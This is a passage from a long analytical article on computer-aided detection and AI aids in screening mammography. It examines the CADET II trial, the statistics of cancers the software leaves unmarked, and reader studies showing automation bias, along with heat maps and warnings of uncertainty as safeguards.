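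Another objection was that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. In the 2007 study, facilities had used it for an average of 18 months. Leaving out the first three months made little difference, and the effect did not change significantly over time. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found the same results. Inexperience is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of benefit.

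The age of the data was a fairer complaint in 2011. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee that CAD had improved greatly since the period Fenton had studied. The 2011 study used only film. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that scanning the films could add noise and make the software less accurate, though they cited small studies in which CAD had similar effects with film and digital images. Lehman's study largely settled the question for digital mammograms up to 2009. It offers little evidence about deep-learning software, which came later.

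The hardest objection to test is that radiologists used CAD incorrectly. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast-imaging consultancy, told Yee that some looked at the marks before the images, the reverse of the order on the label, and that this could lead to unnecessary biopsies. Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists rejected the 2007 findings but that prominent ones still worried about misuse. None of the three evaluations recorded whether radiologists looked at the images or the marks first. Fenton and colleagues did not know whether a radiologist had used CAD on a particular mammogram. They assumed that facilities used it on every mammogram once they had it, and acknowledged this as a limitation. If some radiologists left it switched off, the studies would have underestimated its effects, good or bad.

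If misuse was common, these studies may underestimate what careful radiologists could achieve with CAD. They still measure its effect on women in practice, because any screening programme includes patients of careless radiologists. Lehman and colleagues accepted that proper training might improve results.

Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Yee, "We may be getting complacent as CAD has gotten better." She suggested that radiologists may have stopped following up subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcifications. Her explanation is a conjecture, but it closely describes false reassurance. It does not depend on the order of reading, so it would also apply to radiologists who follow the label.

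### How an average can hide harm to unmarked cancers

Testing Berg's suggestion requires knowing whether the software marked each cancer. The three evaluations compared mammograms read with and without CAD, but did not record which cancers were marked. Detection of unmarked cancers could therefore have fallen sharply with little change in the average detection rate.

| | Cancers | Change in sensitivity with CAD | Change in cancers found |
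|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 850 | +2 points | +17 |
| Unmarked | 150 | −15 points | −22.5 |
| All | 1,000 | −0.55 points | −5.5 |

With CAD, radiologists find 17 cancers they would otherwise have missed and miss 22 to 23 they would otherwise have found, so overall sensitivity falls by only about half a percentage point. If CAD raised sensitivity for marked cancers by about 2.6 points instead of 2, overall sensitivity would not change, but women with unmarked cancers would be just as badly off.

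Few studies could detect a half-point change in sensitivity. By the usual formula, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 84.45% would need about 67,000 cancers in each group. At five cancers per 1,000 women, that is more than 13 million mammograms in each group. Fenton and colleagues estimated in 2007 that researchers would need about 750,000 mammograms in total to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity well. At the same cancer rate, a study of that size could reliably detect a change of a little over three points. Lehman's study was smaller, and its raw counts give a margin of error of about three points either way. A null result from any of these studies is therefore compatible with both the harm in the example and no harm.

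A study that recorded the marks could be much smaller. Suppose that radiologists find half of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 35% with it. The study would then need only about 170 unmarked cancers in each group, or about 1,100 cancers per group, marked and unmarked, if 15% are unmarked. Lehman's study was nearly large enough, with 2,520 cancers in the group read with CAD and 639 in the group read without it. But the researchers would also have had to run the software on the mammograms read without CAD, to learn which cancers it would have left unmarked.

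Cancer type is the nearest substitute in the published results. Calcifications, which CAD marks best, are a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. Invasive cancers more often appear as masses. If marks help and missing marks harm, radiologists using CAD should find more in situ cancers and fewer invasive ones. In the 2007 study, the in situ rate rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after facilities adopted CAD, and the invasive rate fell from 2.98 to 2.63. In Lehman's study, the in situ rate was 1.19 with CAD and 0.95 without, and the invasive rate was 2.91 with CAD and 3.05 without.

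The pattern fits only weakly. The in situ increase was statistically significant in Lehman's study but not in the 2007 one, and neither difference in invasive cancers was significant. In the 2011 study, sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with and without CAD (odds ratio 0.96, 0.75–1.24). The marks on calcifications could also help radiologists find more in situ cancers without making them any worse at finding masses.

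The way these studies define a missed cancer adds to the uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening, whichever came first. If a radiologist overlooked a faint tumour and another found it at the next annual screening, the study counted the first reading as correct. Such cases may be common, since blind reviewers in ImageChecker's approval study judged that 27% of cancers had warranted recall at the previous screening. Slow-growing cancers are especially likely to go uncounted because they may cause no symptoms before the next screening, so the sensitivity figures will not show whether CAD leads radiologists to miss more of them.

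## CADET II: one reader with software in place of two readers

For American radiologists reading alone, CAD supplemented their own reading. In British double reading, it could also replace one of the two readers. A second reader searches the whole mammogram, but software does not help the remaining reader find a cancer it leaves unmarked. CADET II, the second Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial, was the main British test of replacing a reader with CAD.

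### Reading the same women's mammograms both ways

A shortage of readers motivated CADET II. *The CADET trial* (Arney, 2008), an article from the trial's funder, Cancer Research UK, reports that some areas were screening women every three and a half or four years instead of every three. In an earlier study, CADET I, one reader with CAD found as many cancers in more than 10,000 mammograms from 1996 as the two original readers had. But readers of old films may recall more freely because they don't face the pressures of real practice, so the researchers repeated the comparison in live screening.

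*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 31,057 women screened in Manchester, Coventry and Nottingham. The researchers randomly assigned batches of films to double reading (1,152 women), one reader with CAD (1,182) or both (28,723). The main comparison covers 28,204 women from the last group. Both methods were tested on the same cancers, so differences between groups of women could not distort the result. The two small groups would have contained only about nine cancers each.

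The software was a later version of ImageChecker that analysed scanned films. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Detection in Women Undergoing Screening Mammography* (2007), the reader saw the marks only after a first read, and could consult a colleague if the reader's assessment differed from the software's results. Double reading included the usual arbitration.

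| | Double reading | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD recalled about 150 more women than two readers did and found one fewer cancer. Only the difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.89 for the difference in cancers found).

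### How equal the two regimes were

Gilbert and colleagues designed CADET II as an equivalence trial. In such a trial, researchers set the largest difference they will tolerate in advance, and call two methods equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The paper's abstract gives no margin. Its p-value of 0.89 means that chance could easily have produced the observed difference, but it does not show that the true difference is small.

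*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a Swedish systematic review by Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), gives a confidence interval of −7.4 to +6.6 percentage points for the difference in the share of cancers detected. One reader with CAD might therefore find about seven fewer of every 100 cancers than two readers, or about seven more. The British programme was detecting over 15,000 cancers a year, so the largest loss in that range would be more than 1,000 cancers a year. In a University of Aberdeen press release, *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors' workload*, the statistician Stephen Duffy said that "we can now say for certain" that the system was as good as standard practice, but the trial was too small to support that certainty.

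Both sensitivities are also probably too high, which Azavedo and colleagues attribute to incomplete follow-up. Both regimes found 170 of the cancers, only double reading found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found the other 28. These make up all 227 cancers in the count, so it includes none that both regimes missed. If a hypothetical 70 more had come to light before the next screening, sensitivity would have been about 67% for both regimes. Readers and software tend to miss the same cancers, so those absent from the count probably include many that the software left unmarked.

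The trial also had no group in which one reader worked without software, so it cannot show how much the software's marks contributed. Azavedo and colleagues cite evidence that a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 5% to 17%. On that basis, one reader alone would have found between 170 and 190 cancers, compared with the 199 found by two readers. One reader with CAD found 198, so the software probably helped, though some of the gain may have come from recalling women more readily.

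Gilbert predicted in the press release that CAD would improve detection in countries where only one person reads each mammogram. CADET II did not test this prediction, and the large American evaluations found no clear gain.

### Equal totals from different cancers

A quarter of the 227 cancers were found by only one of the two reading methods. As in the earlier British trial, some of this disagreement would occur between any two readings of the same films, even without software. Still, replacing the second reader would have meant finding 28 cancers that double reading missed and missing 29 that it found. The tumours found only by double reading did not differ significantly in pathology from those found only with CAD, so there is no sign that either group was more dangerous.

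The cancers did differ in how they looked on the mammogram. Experienced radiologists reviewed the films and the software's marks for *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, by James, Gilbert and colleagues (2010). The table combines that study's counts, as published by Yee (2010) in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, with figures on dismissed marks from AuntMinnie's conference report *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*. It leaves out eight cancers whose appearance the researchers could not classify.

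| Appearance of the cancer | Found by both | Double reading only | Reader with CAD only | Correctly marked by the software | Correct marks the reader dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 116 | 13 | 16 | 87% | 6 of 117 |
| Calcifications | 41 | 6 | 7 | 100% | 5 of 48 |
| Parenchymal deformity | 6 | 7 | 1 | 50% | 4 of 7 |
| Asymmetric density | 2 | 1 | 3 | 80% | not reported |

A parenchymal deformity is a distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue, usually without a lump at its centre. Double readers found 13 of the 14 cancers with this appearance, and the reader with CAD found 7. Of the six cancers that appeared as asymmetric densities, where one breast has a denser patch than the other, the reader with CAD found 5 and double readers found 3. The two methods were about equally good at finding masses and calcifications.

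The software marks deformities poorly because, as Yee explains, its algorithms look for a dense centre. This fits the explanation James and colleagues favoured, that the reader with CAD missed deformities because the software had not marked them. But the reader did no better on the deformities that the software had marked correctly. The software correctly marked 7 of the 14 deformities, and the reader dismissed 4 of those marks and recalled the other 3 women. The reader recalled 7 of the 14 women in total, so the other 4 must have been among the 7 without a correct mark. These numbers are tiny and combine two separate reports, but they provide no evidence that better marking alone would have closed the gap with double reading.

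### Dismissed marks and missing marks

Gilbert's team also checked whether the software had correctly marked the 29 cancers that only the double readers found. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, a March 2009 conference report, says that 68% had a correct mark. The single reader therefore dismissed correct marks on about 20 cancers, and about 9 had no correct mark. The later conference report covers only the 201 cancers with data on marks, and puts the dismissed marks at 16. By either count, more than half of the cancers the single reader missed had a correct mark. Neither report says how many of the others had no mark at all and how many had marks only in the wrong places.

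Readers dismissed marks mainly on cancers that were hard to see. They dismissed marks on 12 of 31 subtle cancers and on only 4 of the more obvious ones. Breast density, lesion size and the number of marks made no apparent difference. Gilbert told the conference that readers seem "to behave inconsistently in a small proportion of cases".

The software appears to have correctly marked 84% of the 28 cancers found only by the reader with CAD, or about 23 or 24, though the March report's wording is unclear. If so, the reader with CAD found about four more of the correctly marked cancers than double readers did, and four or five fewer of the rest.

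This would be expected if marks help and a second person is better than software at finding cancers the software misses. But the evidence for the second part is about nine cancers that only double readers found and about five that only the reader with CAD found. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

The same exchange could be much larger without changing the total, as an invented example shows. Suppose one reader finds 50 of every 100 unmarked cancers and a second reader finds another 15. If software replaces the second reader, those 15 are missed, because the software did not mark them. If the absence of marks also reassures the remaining reader as much as it seems to have reassured Taplin's radiologists, that reader finds a fifth fewer, 40 instead of 50. The combined loss is then 25 of every 100 unmarked cancers.

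If the software marks four cancers in five, a reader with CAD can make up for missing more of the unmarked cancers by finding 6 or 7 more of every 100 marked cancers than two readers would. The programme's overall detection rate then stays the same, but women with unmarked cancers are considerably worse off. Most of their loss in this example comes from removing the second reader and would occur even if the absence of a mark had no effect on the first reader.

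Arbitration is unlikely to fix this. In AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, Gilbert recommended it for single reading with CAD as a way to keep recalls down. Used that way, it spares some women a recall but doesn't help a woman whom the reader never proposed to recall. Sending every disagreement between reader and software to another person would catch some of the cancers that the software marked and the reader dismissed. But Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) point out in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* that the software produces so many false marks that this would amount to double reading with CAD. This approach would still miss any cancer that neither the reader nor the software had picked out.

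### Khoo's smaller trial

Khoo and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the British programme in 2005, with twelve readers and 6,111 women. Azavedo and colleagues report that one reader with CAD found 91.5% of the known cancers and double reading found 98.4%. The study included about 60 cancers, so the difference was only about four cancers and was not statistically significant. Recall was again higher with CAD, at 6.1% compared with 5.0%.

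Khoo's result is compatible with CADET II's, even though it looks worse for the software, because a loss of 6.9 points lies just inside the larger trial's confidence interval. CADET II deserves more weight because it had nearly four times as many cancers and was better rated for quality. Azavedo and colleagues rated its quality as moderate and Khoo's as low, partly because it was unclear whether Khoo's readers knew each other's decisions.

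The review also included two American comparisons, which it rated low too. Georgian-Smith and colleagues reported 2.0 cancers found per 1,000 examinations by one reader with CAD and 2.4 by two readers. Gromet reported 4.2 and 4.46, although the study's estimate of sensitivity favoured CAD. In all four studies, one reader with CAD found slightly fewer cancers, but the difference was never significant. Azavedo and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether one reader with CAD was at least as accurate as double reading.

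They also warned that CADET II's results might not apply to ordinary clinics, because all of its readers had at least six years' experience. According to the March 2009 report, the less experienced of these readers found somewhat more cancers when reading alone with CAD than in double reading, but they also recalled more women.

### What British screening did next

The investigators hoped CAD would let the same number of readers screen more women, including those aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73, whom the programme planned to add. But Guerriero and colleagues reported that by 2011 the programme had not adopted single reading with CAD, and most units still used film and double reading.

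Cost is one reason for caution about replacing the second reader with software. In a cost model based on CADET II, removing the second reader would save £1,176 per 1,000 women screened. In the largest screening units, extra recalls would cost £764 and equipment, maintenance and training another £639, so using one reader with software would cost £227 more overall. In the smallest units, it would cost £590 more.

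CAD would have saved money in large and average units if it had raised the recall rate by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, or if every reader had been a radiologist. Britain had already eased its shortage of readers by training radiographers to read mammograms, which made the second reader cheaper and the software harder to justify.

The model treated the two regimes as finding equal numbers of cancers, so it assigned no cost to differences in which women's cancers they missed. Modern AI has since revived the idea of giving software a larger part in British screening. In November 2025 researchers registered EDITH, a trial planned for 660,000 women, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

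## Reader studies of wrong output from modern AI

Deep-learning software also misses cancers, and researchers at the University of Nottingham have studied what experienced readers do when that happens. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme to interpret 60 mammograms without AI, and then to interpret them again six weeks later with a commercial AI aid from Lunit. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked. The researchers presented the results at a meeting in November 2025, and *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

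### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

The AI gives each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100, and in this study it displayed every region that scored at least 10. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed the other 14. It also put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader recalled 5 or 6 of these women instead of 10. On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader recalled 8 or 9 healthy women instead of 11.

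AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. The researchers used a paired test that ranks the changes, and with ten readers it can give a value this low only if all ten changed in the same direction. So every reader evidently recalled fewer of the 14 women in the second round. The fall resembles the 25-point gap in the 2004 experiment, but differences between groups of readers cannot explain it, because the same people read the cases both times.

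The 14 cancers may not all have been unmarked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes a passage from the *Radiology* article about cases where the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could mean that it marked nothing or that it marked the wrong area. The 32-point fall is therefore an estimate for cancers the AI missed, and the fall for unmarked cancers alone could be larger or smaller.

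Of the 60 women in the set, two-thirds had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28. Like that of the 2004 experiment, the result can be used to estimate the chance that a reader overlooks a cancer the AI has missed more reliably than the total number of cancers a screening programme would miss. Even that chance may depend on the setting, because readers who see so many cancers may recall women more readily than they would at work. Without AI, these readers recalled most of the healthy women in the false-alarm group.

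### How much a stricter standard could explain

With the AI, readers recalled fewer women whose cancers it had missed and fewer healthy women whose mammograms it had falsely marked. Following the AI should have led them to recall more of the healthy women, since it had marked something on each of their mammograms. A stricter standard for recall would explain why readers recalled fewer women in both groups.

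The odds of recall give a rough idea of how much it could explain. The figures in this table are calculated from the median reader's results.

| Type of case | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Odds of recall fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | 3.9 |
| Normal cases with false marks | 79% | 61% | 2.4 |

If readers had become stricter by a factor of 2.4 in all cases, their sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. That would explain 20 points of the 32-point drop. The other 12 points would need another explanation, such as false reassurance or reduced search.

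This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The false marks may have prompted some recalls, in which case readers had become even stricter than the factor of 2.4 suggests. Or the marks may have reassured readers, because many of the marks could have had low scores. AuntMinnie reproduces one normal mammogram from the study with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers picked out an area for recall on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. Readers may take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that an area is normal. If that was common, readers were responding to particular scores, and a general change in strictness explains less of the loss on the missed cancers. The 26 correctly marked cancers could not easily show which explanation is right, since correct marks would raise recall while a stricter standard lowered it.

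Another problem is that every reader worked without AI first, so any change between the first and second readings of the same cases looks like an effect of the AI. Readers who had recalled most of the women the first time might well have been more selective six weeks later without any software. The British trial of ImageChecker avoided this problem by randomizing the order for each reader. The agreement among all ten Nottingham readers doesn't rule out an order effect, because they all had the same order.

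Still, at least on the figures above, a change that affected all cases alike would not explain all of the loss on the cancers the AI missed. The study is good evidence that readers using AI can miss many cancers they would have recalled unaided, but much weaker evidence that the AI's failure to mark those cancers caused a loss of 32 points.

Hall and the radiologist Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the study, were generous in thinking that readers had handled the false marks well. Readers did better on those cases with the AI than without it, but they still recalled more than half of the healthy women.

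The researchers urged manufacturers to set their thresholds so that AI misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also said the number of marks should not increase, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Lowering the threshold adds marks, so a manufacturer could meet both requests only with a better program.

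### Where the readers looked

Eye-tracking should help separate the explanations for missed cancers. A reader who never looks at a tumour makes a search error, one who looks too briefly to register it makes a recognition error, and one who studies it and then dismisses it makes a decision error. Reduced search should produce more search errors, while false reassurance and a stricter standard should produce more decision errors.

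On the cancers the AI missed, the Nottingham readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Average fixation length also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, probably on the false alarms. The researchers report this drop for false alarms both in their meeting abstract and in a passage Hall quotes from their article, which describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers instead.

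Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to a contraction in the readers' visual search, but the gaze data show only a small one. Fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or from about 14 to about 13 in a 30-second reading. Readers made 6% fewer fixations but lost about 45% of the recalls they had made unaided. If cancer detection were proportional to the number of fixations, sensitivity would have fallen by about 4 points.

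An average over the whole mammogram could hide a larger change at the tumour, where even one missing fixation matters a great deal. The measure also seems to capture only the longer pauses, because the recorded fixations, at about half a second each, fill only a quarter of the reading time. Checking whether readers looked at the missed cancers at all would be a better test than counting how often they paused overall.

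Cause and effect may also run the other way, with recall decisions affecting gaze. Readers in this study outlined the areas that they thought warranted recall, which gave them a reason to look at those areas for longer. Fewer recalls would then lead to fewer or shorter fixations. The researchers say that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, and the missed cancers and false alarms are also the cases in which readers are known to have recalled fewer women.

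The p-values for gaze also call for some caution. AuntMinnie reports 0.001 for the change in fixation length, which is lower than the paired test can produce from ten readers. The researchers must have treated each reading, not each reader, as a data point. That makes a very small change easier to detect, but readings by the same person are not independent.

AI helped radiologists overall in an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read 150 screening examinations with and without AI, and half of the examinations had cancer. The software, which Hall (2025) identifies as Transpara, scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100 and put each examination in a risk category.

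| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

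The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing would give an area of 0.5. The area does not depend on how strict the reader is, so the improvement means radiologists became better at telling the two groups apart.

The readers also looked at lesions for longer and covered about a seventh less of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is a fair description when the AI has marked the cancer. An unmarked cancer, however, lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. This way of searching could therefore improve average results while making unmarked cancers harder to find.

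The average gain does not rule out a large loss on cancers the software missed. Each of the 12 radiologists read 75 cancers, giving 900 readings, and with AI they recalled the woman in 50 more of them. In an invented example, the software misses 5 of the 75 cancers, and sensitivity on those five falls by 32 points, as in Nottingham. The radiologists would then make about 19 fewer recalls on those five cancers. They could still make 50 more recalls overall if their sensitivity on the other 70 cancers rose by 8 points, compared with 6 points if the AI's misses did no harm. Researchers could not distinguish these two situations in a study of this size without analysing the missed cancers separately.

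Gommers accepted that relying too much on wrong output could lead to missed cancers. But according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), she considered the risk relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. The software's accuracy determines how often a woman's cancer goes unmarked, but not how likely the radiologist is to find an unmarked cancer, which the Nottingham group tried to measure.

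Her team also classified the missed cancers by type of error, and *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade summary, reports that the error rates were unchanged with AI. If the narrower search had often led radiologists to overlook tumours, search errors should have become more common. The unchanged rates are mildly reassuring, but the AI misses few of the cancers in an ordinary set, so the test would not have detected a problem confined to those cancers.

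Marks do not always narrow the search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas found the lesions sooner and looked at them for longer. But they also spent more time on each image, and their gaze covered more of the lungs. The effect of marks on gaze may depend as much on the display and the task as on any general tendency to let software do the searching.

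### Wrong categories

Other experimenters have given readers a wrong answer instead of leaving a cancer unmarked. Radiologists commonly grade mammograms with BI-RADS, a scale on which 1 means nothing to report, 2 means a benign finding and 5 means cancer is very likely. Software can suggest a category, and an experimenter can easily change the suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were almost 80% and just under 20%.

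These are the largest effects in the research on mammography AI, but they do not measure the harm done by wrong suggestions alone. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, rather than with unaided readings of the same mammograms, so the gap includes any benefit from the correct suggestions. If the least experienced radiologists would have scored 50% unaided, for example, half of their 60-point gap would be that benefit. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, credits the experiment with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong far too often.

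A wrong category also differs from a missing mark. Category 2 beside a cancer is an explicit diagnosis of a benign finding, on the same scale the reader has to use for the answer, so the reader can agree without further thought. A missing mark leaves the reader to decide what to infer, since the program may have found nothing or may have scored the tumour just below the threshold for display. One would expect the category to have more influence, so experiments of this kind probably overstate the effect of a missing mark. However, a reader who has noticed a tumour will at least see that category 2 contradicts this and may look again, whereas the disagreement is easier to overlook when a mark is missing.

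A low score for the whole examination falls between the two, and Gommers thought that such scores had reassured the radiologists in her study.

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) used a real AI program but altered some of its answers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They read them first unaided, then with the program's suggested categories, and finally with the categories and a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the program. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

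When the radiologists saw the altered category before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In other cases, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they changed a correct answer to match the altered category in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

Those two figures are close, so reading the mammogram first made almost no difference in the Milan researchers' experiment. This is surprising because reading first is the standard protection against being led by software, and the researchers recommend it, as Pesapane does in his own article. Committing to an answer did not stop radiologists from abandoning it when the software showed an explicit category that disagreed. A missing mark might overturn fewer decisions than an explicit category does. A clinic could also forbid readers to withdraw a recall after seeing the output, a rule the experiment evidently did not have.

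The AI did not cause every wrong answer in that 36.1%, because radiologists often differ by one category on the same mammogram and some would have chosen the altered category anyway. The figure also combines suggestions that were too high with ones that were too low, and only the low ones resemble a missed cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers present the study as a demonstration that wrong advice influences readers and that the influence can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

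A different experiment suggests that readers may resist a wrong AI opinion better than a wrong human one. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had roughly twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when an incorrect first opinion came from AI rather than a person. But the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so more of its errors would have been false alarms. If readers dismiss false alarms more easily than they notice missed cancers, that could explain some of the difference.

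### Experience as protection

In both experiments with wrong categories, experienced radiologists followed the software less often. The last column gives the share of readings in which the Milan radiologists followed an altered category they saw before deciding. Its middle figure is calculated from the other results.

| Experience | Dratsch and colleagues: right category after a correct suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: right category after a wrong suggestion | Milan study: followed an altered category |
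|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30.0% |

The Milan column is weak evidence by itself, because each group had two radiologists and the difference between the least and most experienced is 7 readings out of 60. Dratsch and colleagues had larger groups and found a clearer gradient. However, the significant difference they report in how readily radiologists followed wrong suggestions concerns suggested categories that were too high. Experience evidently helped radiologists resist false alarms, but it is less clear whether it helped as much when the suggestion made a cancer look harmless.

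*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, reports the most encouraging result. Residents who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging did about equally well whether the AI output was right or wrong. Misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, but they found these cases hard even when the AI was correct, choosing the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of them.

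A few months of specialist training does not necessarily solve the problem. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their recalls of the cancers the AI had missed fell by almost half. The residents were also shown an explicit risk estimate, which an informed reader can recognise as implausible, but a missing mark is hard to recognise as implausible unless the reader has already seen the cancer.

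The analysis of the best readers in the ImageChecker trial suggested that experienced readers also have more to lose, while beginners may gain a good deal from correct marks. Pesapane mentions another study in *Radiology*, published a week after the Nottingham one, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. A programme could find that its least experienced readers benefit most from AI on the cancers it marks, while the cancers it leaves unmarked reduce detection most among its best readers.

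Clauser adds that experience with an AI aid can be a hazard, because radiologists used to good results may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. Such tests could reveal that the program had begun to leave more cancers unmarked, though they would not help a reader find any particular one.

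### Heat maps and warnings of uncertainty

In the Milan study, showing a heat map beside the AI's category appeared to halve the rate at which altered suggestions misled radiologists. When the radiologists saw the suggestion before answering, the share of readings in which they followed it fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. When they answered first, the rate of wrongly changed answers fell from 33.9% to 17.2%.

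The effect was smaller in the researchers' statistical model. After adjustment, heat maps multiplied the odds of following an altered suggestion by 0.56, which would lower the original 36.1% to about 24% rather than 17.8%. The heat maps also came in the last session, when the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice and worked with the AI once. Familiarity with either could have made them harder to mislead.

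Heat maps may not help radiologists find cancers that AI really misses. The researchers changed the program's category but kept its original heat maps. Where the program had correctly detected a tumour and the researchers then lowered the category, the heat map would probably still have highlighted the tumour, giving the radiologist good evidence against the altered answer. When a program fails to detect a tumour, its heat map will be blank at that spot or bright somewhere else, and either could make the radiologist more confident that the spot is harmless.

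Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, had found much less benefit in a larger group. They recruited 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 examinations, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The suggested category was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, too high for four and too low for the other four. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heat map, and others could open both the heat map and a list of features that had supposedly led to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand. The radiologists followed both correct and incorrect suggestions whichever version they had.

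In the second part of the experiment, the researchers showed different groups a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, or no video. The videos also had little effect on how far wrong suggestions swayed participants. Similarly, in the experiments on volunteers, even strong warnings did not reduce misses of unmarked targets.

This experiment is better protected against order effects than the Milan one because its 92 radiologists were assigned at random to the different versions. However, it was an online exercise, and the radiologists had to click to see the heat map. Together with the way the Milan researchers altered the suggestions, it gives little reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard. Pesapane warns that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and advises readers to treat it as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance.

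A newer proposal is for the AI to indicate when its output is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a program of this kind, which Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Harvard, and her colleagues presented in Chicago at the end of 2026. The program sorts cases into three zones: one where the reader can trust a positive result, one where the reader can trust a negative result, and one where its output is uncertain and readers should rely on their own judgement. Readers' mean sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the new version. Specificity did not differ significantly.

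The gain is large, but the test set was very different from real screening. About a third of the women whom the unaided readers judged to be clear had cancer. Bahl called for larger studies and for tests in varied screening populations.

For unmarked cancers, the benefit depends on whether the program reports low confidence when it is likely to miss a tumour. If a faint tumour produces an uncertain result, the case would go to the third zone, where the reader knows to ignore the AI and search as usual. This is better than a missing mark, which looks the same whether the program was confident or nearly displayed one. But if the program misses a tumour with high confidence, the case goes to the zone for trustworthy negative results. The reader is then told explicitly that the woman is well, and has more reason to believe it than an ordinary AI aid would have given.

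## Clinical trials in which readers saw the AI's output

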